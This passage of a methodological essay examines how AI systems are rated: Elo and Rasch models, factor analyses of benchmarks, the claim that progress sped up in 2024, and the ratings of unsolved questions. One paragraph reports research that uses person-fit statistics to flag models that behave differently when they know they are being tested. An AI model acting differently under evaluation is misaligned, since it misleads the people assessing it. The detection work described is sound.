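Multidimensional Elo gives each player a list of numbers, so it doesn't rank the players by itself, as Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* gets a ranking from an imaginary game. One player chooses a mixture of agents to make the score high, and an opponent chooses a mixture of tasks to make it low. At the equilibrium, neither can gain by changing their mixture, and each agent's value is its average score on the opponent's mixture of tasks. In the crossing example, the opponent has to choose P and Q equally often, because any other mixture would favour one of the specialists, and A and B therefore tie.

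The Rasch model also produced a tie, but here a tie doesn't imply that each agent has an even chance on each puzzle. Marris and colleagues regard such ties as a strength, because agents in a cycle with one another should get the same rating.

The method can change conclusions. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* applied it to 20 agents, one of them human, on 54 Atari games and found that the human tied with the best AI systems. The paper suggests that these systems looked better than human in ordinary averages because the collection has too many games that suit them.

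However, the equilibrium can change sharply when the results change only slightly, so a small measurement error may decide which games count. The method also assumes an opponent who looks for every weakness. That makes sense for a security test, but a company that wants help with its accounts has no opponent picking the hardest ones.

### How much of the variation one factor explains

Whether AI systems need more than one number depends on how often their results cross. Most researchers have studied this using scores on whole benchmarks. They use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among AI models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside variation peculiar to one benchmark. To decide how many components or factors to keep, researchers often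 use parallel analysis, which compares their sizes with those from random data in a table of the same shape.

Benchmarks agree strongly with each other. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026 and found that all twelve benchmarks correlated positively with each other, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard with more models and fewer benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, took a much smaller set of scores, mostly from developers' own reports, and tracked it over time.

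| Study | AI models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 (safety) | 47% | 3 |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the usual share for human intelligence tests. But an AI model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, which raises the correlations between scores even if the underlying skills are quite separate. Suppose a model's mathematics and coding scores are each the sum of general progress, with a standard deviation of 3, and a separate specialty, with a standard deviation of 1. The two scores then correlate at 0.9. Among models released in the same month, the standard deviation of general progress might be only 1, and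 the correlation would drop to 0.5.

When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation by about 15 percentage points.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns prefers a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. This model predicted scores on new tasks better than a scaling-law model that ignores measurement error.

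Someone who only wants to predict results doesn't need to know whether a rating reflects size, release date or some deeper quality, but a buyer comparing three new models from rival laboratories does. The models' ratings may be almost equal, so most of what separates them could be in dimensions that the rating leaves out.

### What the other factors are

Studies disagree about the remaining factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found several stable skills (eight, by Zhu's account) instead of one dominant factor. An earlier study of 29 models found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a project that grades questions by the demands they make, attributes such conflicts partly to benchmarks that don't cover the relevant abilities.

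Zhu reports that the eight-factor study used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component that accounts for more variation than a single benchmark does. Pure noise in a 60 by 44 table would produce components about three times that size, so the rule by itself can keep factors that are only noise. However, *From Benchmarks to Skills* checked that its skills remained after removing tasks or models, which factors produced by noise would not do.

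In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half the variance in benchmark scores, and a second is of borderline significance. Models with high values on the second component do well on agentic tasks and badly on vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because nearly all the highest values belonged to Anthropic's Claude models. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, so the exact shares of variance are somewhat uncertain.

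The essay considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The essay takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

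*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) offers an argument for the deep explanation. Language models all learn by predicting internet text, and this shared objective may dominate their performance whatever training follows. If the contingent explanation is right, a one-dimensional fit reflects how developers currently spend their money, and one specialised product could make it fail.

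Krakauer thinks this has begun to happen with reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onward. A comparison based on four models is very weak, as Krakauer acknowledges. Zhu's much larger table, from nearly two years into the era of reasoning models, still supports only one factor.

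Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. Five such scores with equal variances must have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. More interestingly, two correlations stayed clearly positive, at 0.59 between the two hardest mathematics and science tests and 0.53 between school arithmetic and short programs.

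Safety tests give the clearest example of model rankings reversing from one test to another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included benchmarks that score models on refusing harmful requests and one that scores them on answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on the harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A single number could still describe much of this pattern, but it would measure strictness, and a higher value wouldn't mean a better model. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, and a third factor concerned harm that depends on context.

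Ordinary puzzles reward correct answers and seldom penalise a habit that helps on other tests, so we wouldn't expect such strong negative correlations among them. But the safety results show that a collection of tests with checkable outcomes doesn't always have a large general factor.

### From whole benchmarks to single puzzles

High correlations between benchmarks don't show that the Rasch model fits individual puzzles. If two benchmarks each contained equal numbers of puzzles like P and puzzles like Q, specialists A and B would both score 50% on each benchmark. If weaker and stronger agents with the same kinds of specialty were added, the two benchmarks could give matching ability estimates for every agent while the model's predictions for single puzzles remained badly wrong.

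Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models to each of MMLU's 14,042 questions, which cover 57 subjects. Their two-ability model used the benchmark designers' classification to assign each question to either science and mathematics or everything else. The two abilities had a very high correlation of 0.965, but the analysis found almost no chance that the correlation was above 0.99.

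The two-ability model also predicted hidden answers better than the one-ability model, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. It improved the log-likelihood by 243.6 over roughly 700,000 hidden answers, or about 0.00035 per answer. On average, the second ability therefore raised the predicted probability of the actual answer by a factor of only 1.00035. The difference is statistical evidence against a single ability, but the one-ability model predicts a typical answer almost as well.

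Paquin and Jain draw a stronger conclusion, that MMLU's overall score conflates separate abilities and misleads people who use it to choose models. Of the top 50 models on the whole benchmark, 22% weren't in the top 50 for science and mathematics. But 22% also drop out when models are ranked on a random group of subjects, and 14% do when they are ranked on a random set of questions of the same size, so the displacement doesn't show that science is special. The overall score does hide some exceptions. For about five models in six, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, but for Qwen2-72B, which the paper describes as tuned for reasoning, the science ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher.

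The test could only detect the division the researchers chose. They classed formal logic as non-science, for example, which would partly obscure any real difference between reasoning and recall.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 models and questions from six benchmarks. They scored each structure's predictions of held-out answers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. One general factor scored 0.90, with an average error of 0.23. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95 and lowered the average error to 0.21.

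More complicated structures weren't always better. When the researchers left out the general factor and let the six benchmark factors correlate freely, the score fell to 0.73. None of the structures removed all the dependence between questions. Answers to some pairs of questions still tended to be right or wrong together even after accounting for the factors, perhaps because the questions tested the same fact. The likelihood calculation treats such answers as separate evidence, so it makes the ratings look more certain than they are.

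### Why a false assumption can still predict well

Defenders of a single rating can accept all this and still use the rating, as long as the departures from one dimension are small or cancel out in the predictions they care about. Suppose an agent is rated 200 points above a set of puzzles, which gives it a predicted success rate of 76%. If half the puzzles suit it and half don't, so that its effective lead is half a logit (about 87 points) higher on the first half and lower on the second, its real success rates are 84% and 66%. Its overall rate is 75%, close to the prediction.

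The rating becomes harmful when someone uses the agent only on the half of the puzzles that doesn't suit it. A useful test therefore has to check whether errors are concentrated in a particular kind of puzzle.

If agents have attempted the same puzzles repeatedly, an evaluator can test the one-dimensionality condition directly. In the crossing example, the gap in log-odds between P and Q is 4.6 for A and −4.6 for B, a difference of 9.2 with a standard error of about 1.5. The 88 attempts are therefore enough to rule out one dimension. Most AI evaluators run each agent on each puzzle only once or a few times, which is too few for this comparison on single puzzles.

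An evaluator can check whether one rating per agent is enough by grouping the puzzles. Suppose the ratings predict that an agent will solve 50 of 100 geometry puzzles and 50 of 100 algebra puzzles, and it solves 65 and 35. The total matches the prediction, but each count is off by 15, which is three times the standard deviation of about five expected from chance. The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results, because among hundreds of possible groups, some are likely to be this far off by chance.

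A good value on a general measure of one-factor fit doesn't show that stronger agents do better on every puzzle, as a rating assumes. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a measure may allow a puzzle's link to the factor to be either positive or negative.

Predicting results on an entire hidden benchmark is a harder test than predicting scattered hidden results. Zhu left one benchmark at a time out of the factor calculation, then predicted models' scores on it from their results on the others. For the four benchmarks of economically useful work, three factors predicted better than one with linear methods, reducing the squared error by about 4% of the variation in scores. One factor predicted better with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis had supported only one factor in the same data, so it can't settle on its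 own whether a second number would improve predictions.

Test theorists also look for puzzles that are harder for one group of agents than for other agents of the same estimated ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* uses this check, called differential item functioning, and warns that it detects a difference without explaining it. Paquin and Jain found such differences between families of language models on MMLU.

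Person-fit statistics test one agent at a time by measuring how improbable its pattern of results is, given its rating. An agent that fails easy puzzles but solves hard ones looks suspicious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such a statistic to look for models that behave differently because they know they are being tested. They told models to be as cautious as possible on some questions, and the statistic flagged at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models.

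But the method relies on the ratings to determine which puzzles are easy. In the crossing example, all the ratings are equal and every result has a predicted chance of one half, so every pattern with the same number of attempts is equally probable. The statistic would not identify either specialist as unusual.

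## Whether ratings survive a change of participants, and what their distances mean

Two evaluators who use the same puzzles will rarely test the same agents. If one finds that puzzle Q is 200 points harder than puzzle P, the other can use this result only if different agents would have produced about the same gap. People also tend to treat rating points as equal units of ability. If the best agents gained 100 points last year and 200 this year, we can conclude that progress doubled in speed only if 100 points represent the same amount of ability at both levels.

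### Rasch's requirement

Rasch thought that measurement requires a property he called specific objectivity. The result of comparing two questions shouldn't depend on who answered them, and the result of comparing two people shouldn't depend on which questions they answered. He took the idea from mechanics. If one push accelerates a light cart twice as much as a heavy one, any other push will too, so the ratio of the carts' masses doesn't depend on which push is used.

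His model has the property because ability cancels out of the gap between two puzzles. If the model is true, ratings from a pool of beginners and from a pool of experts will show the same gap between P and Q, apart from random error. P's own rating may still differ between the pools, because each pool's scale has its own zero.

In practice, the estimates from a joint fit also shift a little whenever somebody adds results. Epoch AI warns that a model's value on its index can change even if nobody has retested the model. Anthropic has built its own version of Epoch AI's index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so values from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

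### Puzzles whose curves cross

Rasch's cancellation works only if all puzzles have the same discrimination. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of solving a puzzle are a(θ − b), where θ is the agent's ability, b is the puzzle's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Suppose puzzle P has a = 2 and b = 0, and puzzle Q has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. An agent with an ability of −2 then has log-odds of 2 × (−2) = −4 on P and 0.5 × (−2.5) = −1.25 on Q.

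| | Puzzle P | Puzzle Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent (ability −2) | 2% | 22% |
| Strong agent (ability 2) | 98% | 68% |

P is harder for the weak agent and Q is harder for the strong one. P might depend on a single technique that an agent either knows or doesn't, while Q might have ambiguous wording that sometimes lets weak agents succeed by luck and misleads strong ones. The two curves cross at an ability of about −0.17, where an agent solves each puzzle 42% of the time.

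A Rasch model fitted to a pool of such weak agents would rate P about 480 points above Q, while one fitted to a pool of strong agents would rate Q about 560 points above P. More matches would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

The two-parameter model handles this better. If the model is correct and the agents in each pool differ enough in ability, both pools will give the same curves for P and Q, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But which puzzle is harder still depends on the agent. Q is harder by the usual definition, because an agent needs an ability of 0.5 for an even chance of solving Q and only 0 for P. Yet the weak agent solves Q about twelve times as often as P.

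Real benchmarks cross in this way too. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's index but different slopes. According to the published values, a model at 135 should score about 10% on ARC-AGI and 30% on WeirdML, while a model at 155 should score 88% and 68%.

Comparisons of agents are safer than comparisons of puzzles here, because both curves rise with ability.

Rasch's followers treat his model as a standard that puzzles have to meet, so if P and Q had unequal discrimination, they would remove one of them from the test rather than abandon the model. Critics reply that discrimination always varies somewhat among real questions. An AI evaluator who kept only puzzles with matching curves would get more stable ratings, but might have to throw out many of the tasks that people care about.

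### Copies of an agent

When a model fits only roughly, the best-fitting ratings are a compromise, and the most numerous agents influence it most. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent in the pool, the best-fitting Elo ratings imply that A beats C only 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, that prediction drops to 63%.

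A and C play as before, but most of their matches are now against copies of B, and those close matches make A and C look nearly equal. As more copies are added, the prediction would approach 57%, the figure implied by the two close pairings alone. Adding copies would not change the prediction if the three win rates agreed with the Elo formula.

Puzzle ratings have the same weakness. In the earlier example of two specialists, A solved P in 20 of 22 attempts and Q in 2 of 22, B did the reverse, and both puzzles got the same rating. Now add nine copies of A with identical records. All eleven agents have 22 successes in 44 attempts, so they still share one rating. But the pool has now solved P in 202 of 242 attempts and Q in only 40 of 242. P's rating falls to 281 points below the agents' and Q's rises to 281 points above, which puts the puzzles 562 points apart. The new ratings also imply that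 B has an 83% chance of solving P, although B solved it in only 9% of its attempts.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because AI developers release many versions of the same model. The model table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has separate entries for four dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and three of GPT-4o.

One remedy is the equilibrium method of *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, which divides an agent's weight among its copies, so adding copies makes no difference. Lanctot and colleagues object that this method may rate agents on only a few tasks, and that it doesn't let the evaluator give important tasks more weight. They prefer treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Some voting rules guarantee that adding a near-copy of one agent won't change the order of the others.

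That protects a ranking of agents. To rank puzzles the same way, an evaluator would have to make the agents the voters, and ten copies of agent A would then cast ten votes. The evaluator would still have to decide how much weight to give a family of similar models.

### Humans and AI systems in one pool

Pools that combine people with AI systems are an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose people solve a screen task 90% of the time and a text-search task 50% of the time, and AI systems do the reverse. All participants then have the same total and therefore the same rating. The screen task is rated 288 points easier than the text search in a pool of 90 people and 10 AI systems, but 288 points harder in a pool of 10 people and 90 AI systems. Each result correctly summarizes its own pool but is misleading about the smaller group in it.

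In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) expects human and AI results to fit one scale poorly. Human brains are much alike, and so are language models, which is why a single factor describes either group fairly well. Lewis thinks a general factor would still appear if language models took human intelligence tests or people took AI benchmarks, but it would be much weaker. The essay presents no combined human and AI data to support this. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly says that AI systems may need different tests from humans, as children need different tests from adults. It also attributes some of the disagreement about how many abilities AI systems have to changes in the systems being studied.

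There is little measured evidence from mixed pools. The Atari comparison in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* has one human entry among 20 agents, and its scores depend on the pool in another way, because each game's scores are scaled from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. If a new agent scored ten times as much as the previous best on some game, every other score on that game, including the human's, would shrink by about nine tenths, even though no one had played worse.

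An evaluator can check whether one scale fits both humans and AI systems by rating the puzzles twice, once using only the human results and once using only the AI results. One scale is enough if the gaps between puzzles agree within the margin of error. If some puzzles' ratings shift a lot relative to the others, the comparison between humans and AI systems depends on how many puzzles of each kind the evaluator included. The check can't detect a disadvantage that affects one group equally on every puzzle, because such a disadvantage has the same effect on the results as lower ability.

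### How much difficulty 100 points represent

In one sense, 100 points mean the same everywhere on the scale, because the scale is defined so that they always multiply the odds of success by about 1.8. But Bradley–Terry strengths predict the same chance of success in every match and space the agents differently. An agent that rises from 1,500 to 1,900 and then to 2,300 takes two equal steps in rating, but its second step in strength is ten times as large as its first. Match results therefore can't show which spacing is right.

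Lewis accepts that such ratings can be a true scale of winning odds. That may be enough in chess, where winning is most of what people mean by being good at the game. It isn't enough for puzzles, because people use them to learn about something other than winning. If one model beats another at programming contests 999 times in 1,000, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but few people would conclude that it is a thousand times better at programming.

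Lewis also objects to how the distances arise. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve turns these scores into abilities of −1, 0 and 2 relative to the benchmark's difficulty, so the second gap is twice the first. A straight line from score to ability would make it 1.65 times the first. The choice of curve matters more near the ends of the scale. The step from 90% to 99% is 6.6 times as large as the step from 50% to 59% under the logistic curve, but the same size under the straight line. The two curves predicted held-out scores equally well when Ho and colleagues compared them.

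The overall pattern of scores hardly depends on the curve. Lewis replaced the values on Epoch's index with the models' ranks, which removes all information about distance, and the ranks still had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values. Claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, however, depend on the distances between models.

Defenders of the ratings can reply that the results do constrain the distances if every puzzle has the same curve, whatever its shape, and the curves differ only in position. Stretching the upper part of the scale would then make the curves of hard puzzles wider than those of easy ones. The two-parameter model also lets the curves differ in width, but they must still have a common shape. Lewis doubts that AI benchmarks meet this condition. If the curves lack a common shape, an evaluator can use Mokken scaling, which assumes only that stronger agents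 do better on every puzzle. It accepts many more kinds of data but gives an order without distances.

### Michell's challenge

Psychologists had this dispute long before anyone rated AI systems. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that his colleagues assume mental abilities are quantities, like length, and build this assumption into their statistical models instead of testing it. Laying two rods end to end shows that their lengths add up, but there is no similar way to combine two people's abilities.

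A test does exist, and it uses only order. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published the theory behind it in 1964. Suppose agent A does at least as well on puzzle Q as agent B does on P, and B does at least as well on R as agent C does on Q. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, then

θ_A − b_Q ≥ θ_B − b_P

θ_B − b_R ≥ θ_C − b_Q

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives θ_A − b_R ≥ θ_C − b_P, so A must do at least as well on R as C does on P. If A does clearly worse, no rising curve can make the model fit. AI evaluators are in a much better position to run this test than psychologists were, because AI systems can repeat a puzzle from a fresh start.

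Michell also pointed out a paradox in the Rasch model. If each agent always solved the puzzles below its level and always failed those above it, the results would rank the agents and puzzles but contain no information about the distances between them. The distances come entirely from inconsistent performance. This is a problem for AI evaluation because an evaluator can change how random a system's output is. A setting that makes the system more consistent could widen the rating gaps without improving its ability.

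### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The most important claim that depends on distances is that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Epoch adds that other quantities needn't be linear in the index. When it launched the index, for example, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

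Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has grown 90% faster since April 2024, and that METR's time horizon shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024. An earlier version of the analysis by Ho and colleagues found the same break in April, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On average, their detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

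Lewis suggests that changes in the benchmarks could have caused the break. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models released at about the same time. Designers also choose questions that separate the current leading models. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones.

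The index gives each benchmark its own slope, so it can accommodate sharper discrimination, but it can mismeasure progress if the fit gets those slopes wrong. Suppose ability grows by one unit a year, and each unit adds 1 to a model's log-odds on the old benchmarks. On a new benchmark, each unit also adds 1 for the weaker models, which took both kinds of test, but adds 2 for later models. The fit bases the new benchmark's slope mainly on the models that took both, so it would convert the later models' yearly gain of 2 in log-odds into two units of ability, and the rate of progress would appear to have doubled.

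It is unclear whether this happened. Lewis found that newer benchmarks have 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones when the fit penalises extreme slopes, and about twice the discrimination when it doesn't. If the unpenalised figure is right, the penalty makes gains on new benchmarks look about a third larger than they are. That could account for part of a 90% acceleration, but not most of it. The rest would have to come from differently shaped curves or the shift towards reasoning tests, and Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

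Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested Epoch's claim by comparing eight kinds of trend on four measures, fitting each trend to earlier data and predicting the months that followed. The index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index all showed acceleration. On these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

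Lewis thinks the three measures that agree are all flawed because they join different sets of tasks. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has 30–40% lower discrimination than the later, harder ones. METR's tasks come from separate collections, and progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the very short tasks and move on to HCAST, whose tasks require many steps in a row. Raising a model's success rate on one step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a chain of ten such steps from 35% to 60%. WeirdML is a single benchmark, and progress on it shows no such speed-up.

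The chain example supports Lewis less than it appears to from the percentages. In log-odds, the scale that matters for the fit, the gain on the chain is only about 1.4 times the gain on the single step.

Another explanation Epoch AI gives for WeirdML is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers haven't trained them much for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. *WeirdML time horizons*, a LessWrong post, similarly finds that one curve fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026, but it adds little independent evidence because it uses the same benchmark.

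The agreement between measures is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses Epoch's index as a sanity check on METR's faster recent trend, which works only if the two don't share a distortion. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that two slopes fit METR's data better than one, even across thousands of trials that each removed a random fifth of the points. That makes it unlikely that a few odd models caused the break, but the post acknowledges that the break could still be an artefact of the tasks.

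On balance, there is good evidence that scores on mathematics and programming tests began to rise faster in 2024. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, because it depends on the choice of curve and benchmarks. Whether AI capability in general sped up remains an open question. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures concentrate on fields where a computer can easily check the answers, which is also where developers have focused their training.

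### Which uses survive

The ranking of agents is the most robust result, at least when the gaps are large and the agents don't specialise. It doesn't depend on the choice of curve, and adding a few agents usually won't change it if the pool has no near-copies. The ranking of puzzles is reliable only for agents in the range of ability where the puzzles' curves don't cross.

Predictions within the pool also don't depend on how the distances are interpreted. A logistic fit and some other curve may give different distances between two models but predict nearly the same success rates, which an evaluator can check directly. Similarly, someone can make a short forecast by extending the trend in Epoch's index by six months and converting the result into expected benchmark scores, without assuming that every index point represents the same amount of capability.

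The exact shape of the capability curve matters when someone claims that progress is exponential or that the latest model was an unusually big step. By the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling. A reader of *General capability* on LessWrong concluded that the exact shape usually doesn't matter if every measure is rising, which seems right for someone choosing between two models.

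People who agree on the vertical axis can still disagree about the trend. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons over time and places recent progress in the curve's nearly straight middle. The curve is judged only on data used to fit it, so it shows that exponential growth wasn't the only possible reading of the data, but it doesn't show that growth was about to slow.

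Claims about rates are still meaningful if they name their unit. Others can check the claim that "log-odds of success on these mathematics questions rose twice as fast after 2024". The claim that "AI progress doubled its speed" also assumes that equal changes in log-odds on those questions represent equal changes in capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends avoiding a single number where possible, by tracking particular milestones or comparing old and new models' outputs side by side. Lewis prefers to look at economic effects, since a change in employment or revenue matters to people whatever it implies about capability.

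## What a rating can say about puzzles nobody solves

People can dispute how much harder one puzzle is than another even when agents sometimes solve both. When every agent fails a puzzle, the results don't show how much harder it is than the others, because a puzzle slightly too hard for the best agent can have the same record as an impossible one. Forecasters care most about these unsolved puzzles.

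### Why the best-fitting rating is infinite

Suppose 20 agents, all rated 1,500, each try a puzzle once and fail. If the puzzle's rating is D, the chance of this record is

L(D) = [1 / (1 + 10^((1500 − D)/400))]^20

The expression in square brackets is the puzzle's chance of winning one match. It rises with D, so a higher rating always makes the record more probable.

| Puzzle's rating | Chance that one agent solves it | Chance that all 20 fail |
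|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 1,900 | 9% | 15% |
| 2,300 | 1% | 82% |
| 2,700 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 3,100 | 0.01% | 99.8% |

The last column approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a higher rating always fits slightly better, a problem called separation. The likelihood equation therefore has no finite solution, because it requires the puzzle's expected wins to equal its actual 20, and any finite rating gives an expected total below 20.

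A program that maximises the likelihood will keep raising an unsolved puzzle's rating until the improvements become too small to register or the rating reaches a limit set by the programmer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, limit every question's difficulty to between −2 and 2, on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

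### A lower bound but no upper bound

The failures do rule out low ratings. To get a bound with 95% confidence, one excludes every rating at which 20 straight failures would have had a chance below 5%. At the boundary, an agent's chance p of solving the puzzle satisfies

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.139. Those odds correspond to a gap of 317 points, so the puzzle's rating is above about 1,817.

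With 200 failures, the bound rises to about 2,229, and with 2,000 it rises to about 2,630. Ten times as many failures let us rule out a chance of success about ten times smaller, which raises the bound by roughly 400 points. Failures by stronger agents raise the bound more. Twenty failures by agents rated 1,900 give a bound of 2,217, almost as high as 200 failures by agents rated 1,500.

No number of failures can put an upper bound on a puzzle's rating. If a puzzle were rated 3,000, there would be about a 97% chance that all 200 of the weaker agents would fail to solve it. At 10,000 this would be almost certain, so 200 failures aren't enough to choose between the two ratings.

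A single success is enough to put an upper limit on the estimate of a puzzle's rating. If one of the original 20 agents solves the puzzle, the puzzle's best-fitting rating is 2,012, with a very wide 95% interval from about 1,690 to 2,660.

### When agents fail together

These bounds assume that the attempts are independent given the ratings. But AI systems often learn from similar data by similar methods, so they may all lack the same technique. In the extreme case where all 20 agents always succeed or fail together, their 20 failures count as only one, and the bound falls from 1,817 to about 988, far below the agents' own rating. If the agents belong to five families whose members always succeed or fail together, the bound is about 1,534.

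Land and Bikel tried to reduce this problem by choosing models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. They kept 114 models but warn that the effective number of independent ones is still lower.

Running the same agent repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, because repeated queries reduce noise without adding independent respondents, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) allows up to 32 attempts per model on each question. If an agent fails all 32, its chance of success is probably below 9%, which would put the question's difficulty for that agent at least 400 points above its rating. Another agent with the same rating might still solve it easily.

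METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. For the tasks it always failed, the later failures added little to what the first had shown.

### Where a finite rating comes from

Evaluators can still publish a finite rating for an unsolved puzzle if they use a prior. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 1,500, and the 20 agents' ratings are fixed at 1,500. The puzzle's most probable rating then depends on the width of the curve.

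| Standard deviation of the prior | Rating if all 20 agents fail | Rating if 5 of the 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 1,872 | 1,653 |
| 350 | 2,055 | 1,679 |
| 700 | 2,249 | 1,688 |

The choice of prior changes a puzzle's rating by 377 points when all the agents fail, but by only 35 points when some succeed. Failures raise the rating, and when there are no successes, only the prior limits how high it goes. More failures would raise it further, but it would still depend on the prior.

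Paquin and Jain used bell-curve priors for the difficulty of MMLU's questions. They argue that with 1,000 models per question, the data outweigh the prior. That is reasonable for questions with mixed results, but if all 1,000 models fail a question, the prior still determines how high its estimated difficulty can go. Paquin and Jain also split the models randomly in half and found that the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. This shows that most of the estimates are repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the values for unsolved questions are right, because the shared prior would give such a question a similar value in both halves.

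Epoch AI changes scores of 0% to 0.1%, which has a similar effect. This turns log-odds of minus infinity into −6.9. If Epoch had chosen 0.01%, the value would be −9.2. The choice hardly matters for a model with many intermediate scores on other benchmarks, but it could matter a great deal for a new benchmark on which every model scores zero.

### *AGI-Elo*'s distance to mastery

*AGI-Elo* uses the rating of a dataset's hardest case to estimate how far AI models are from mastering the whole task. It imagines an agent, which it calls an oracle, that solves even the hardest case with some target probability S. The oracle's rating must be at least

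D_max − 400 × log10((1 − S)/S)

where D_max is the hardest case's rating. The "competency gap" is this number minus the rating of the agent in question.

MMLU's hardest question is rated 2,446 and the best model 2,159, a difference of 287 points. For a target of 99%, the second term of the formula adds 798 points, so the gap is 1,085 points. The 798 points would be the same for every dataset and model. Only the 287 points come from the match results, and they depend on the rating of one question.

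Only 20 agents attempted each MMLU question, and probably none of them correctly answered the highest-rated of the nearly 14,000 questions. If so, the results set no upper limit on that question's rating, and the starting assumptions determined its final value.

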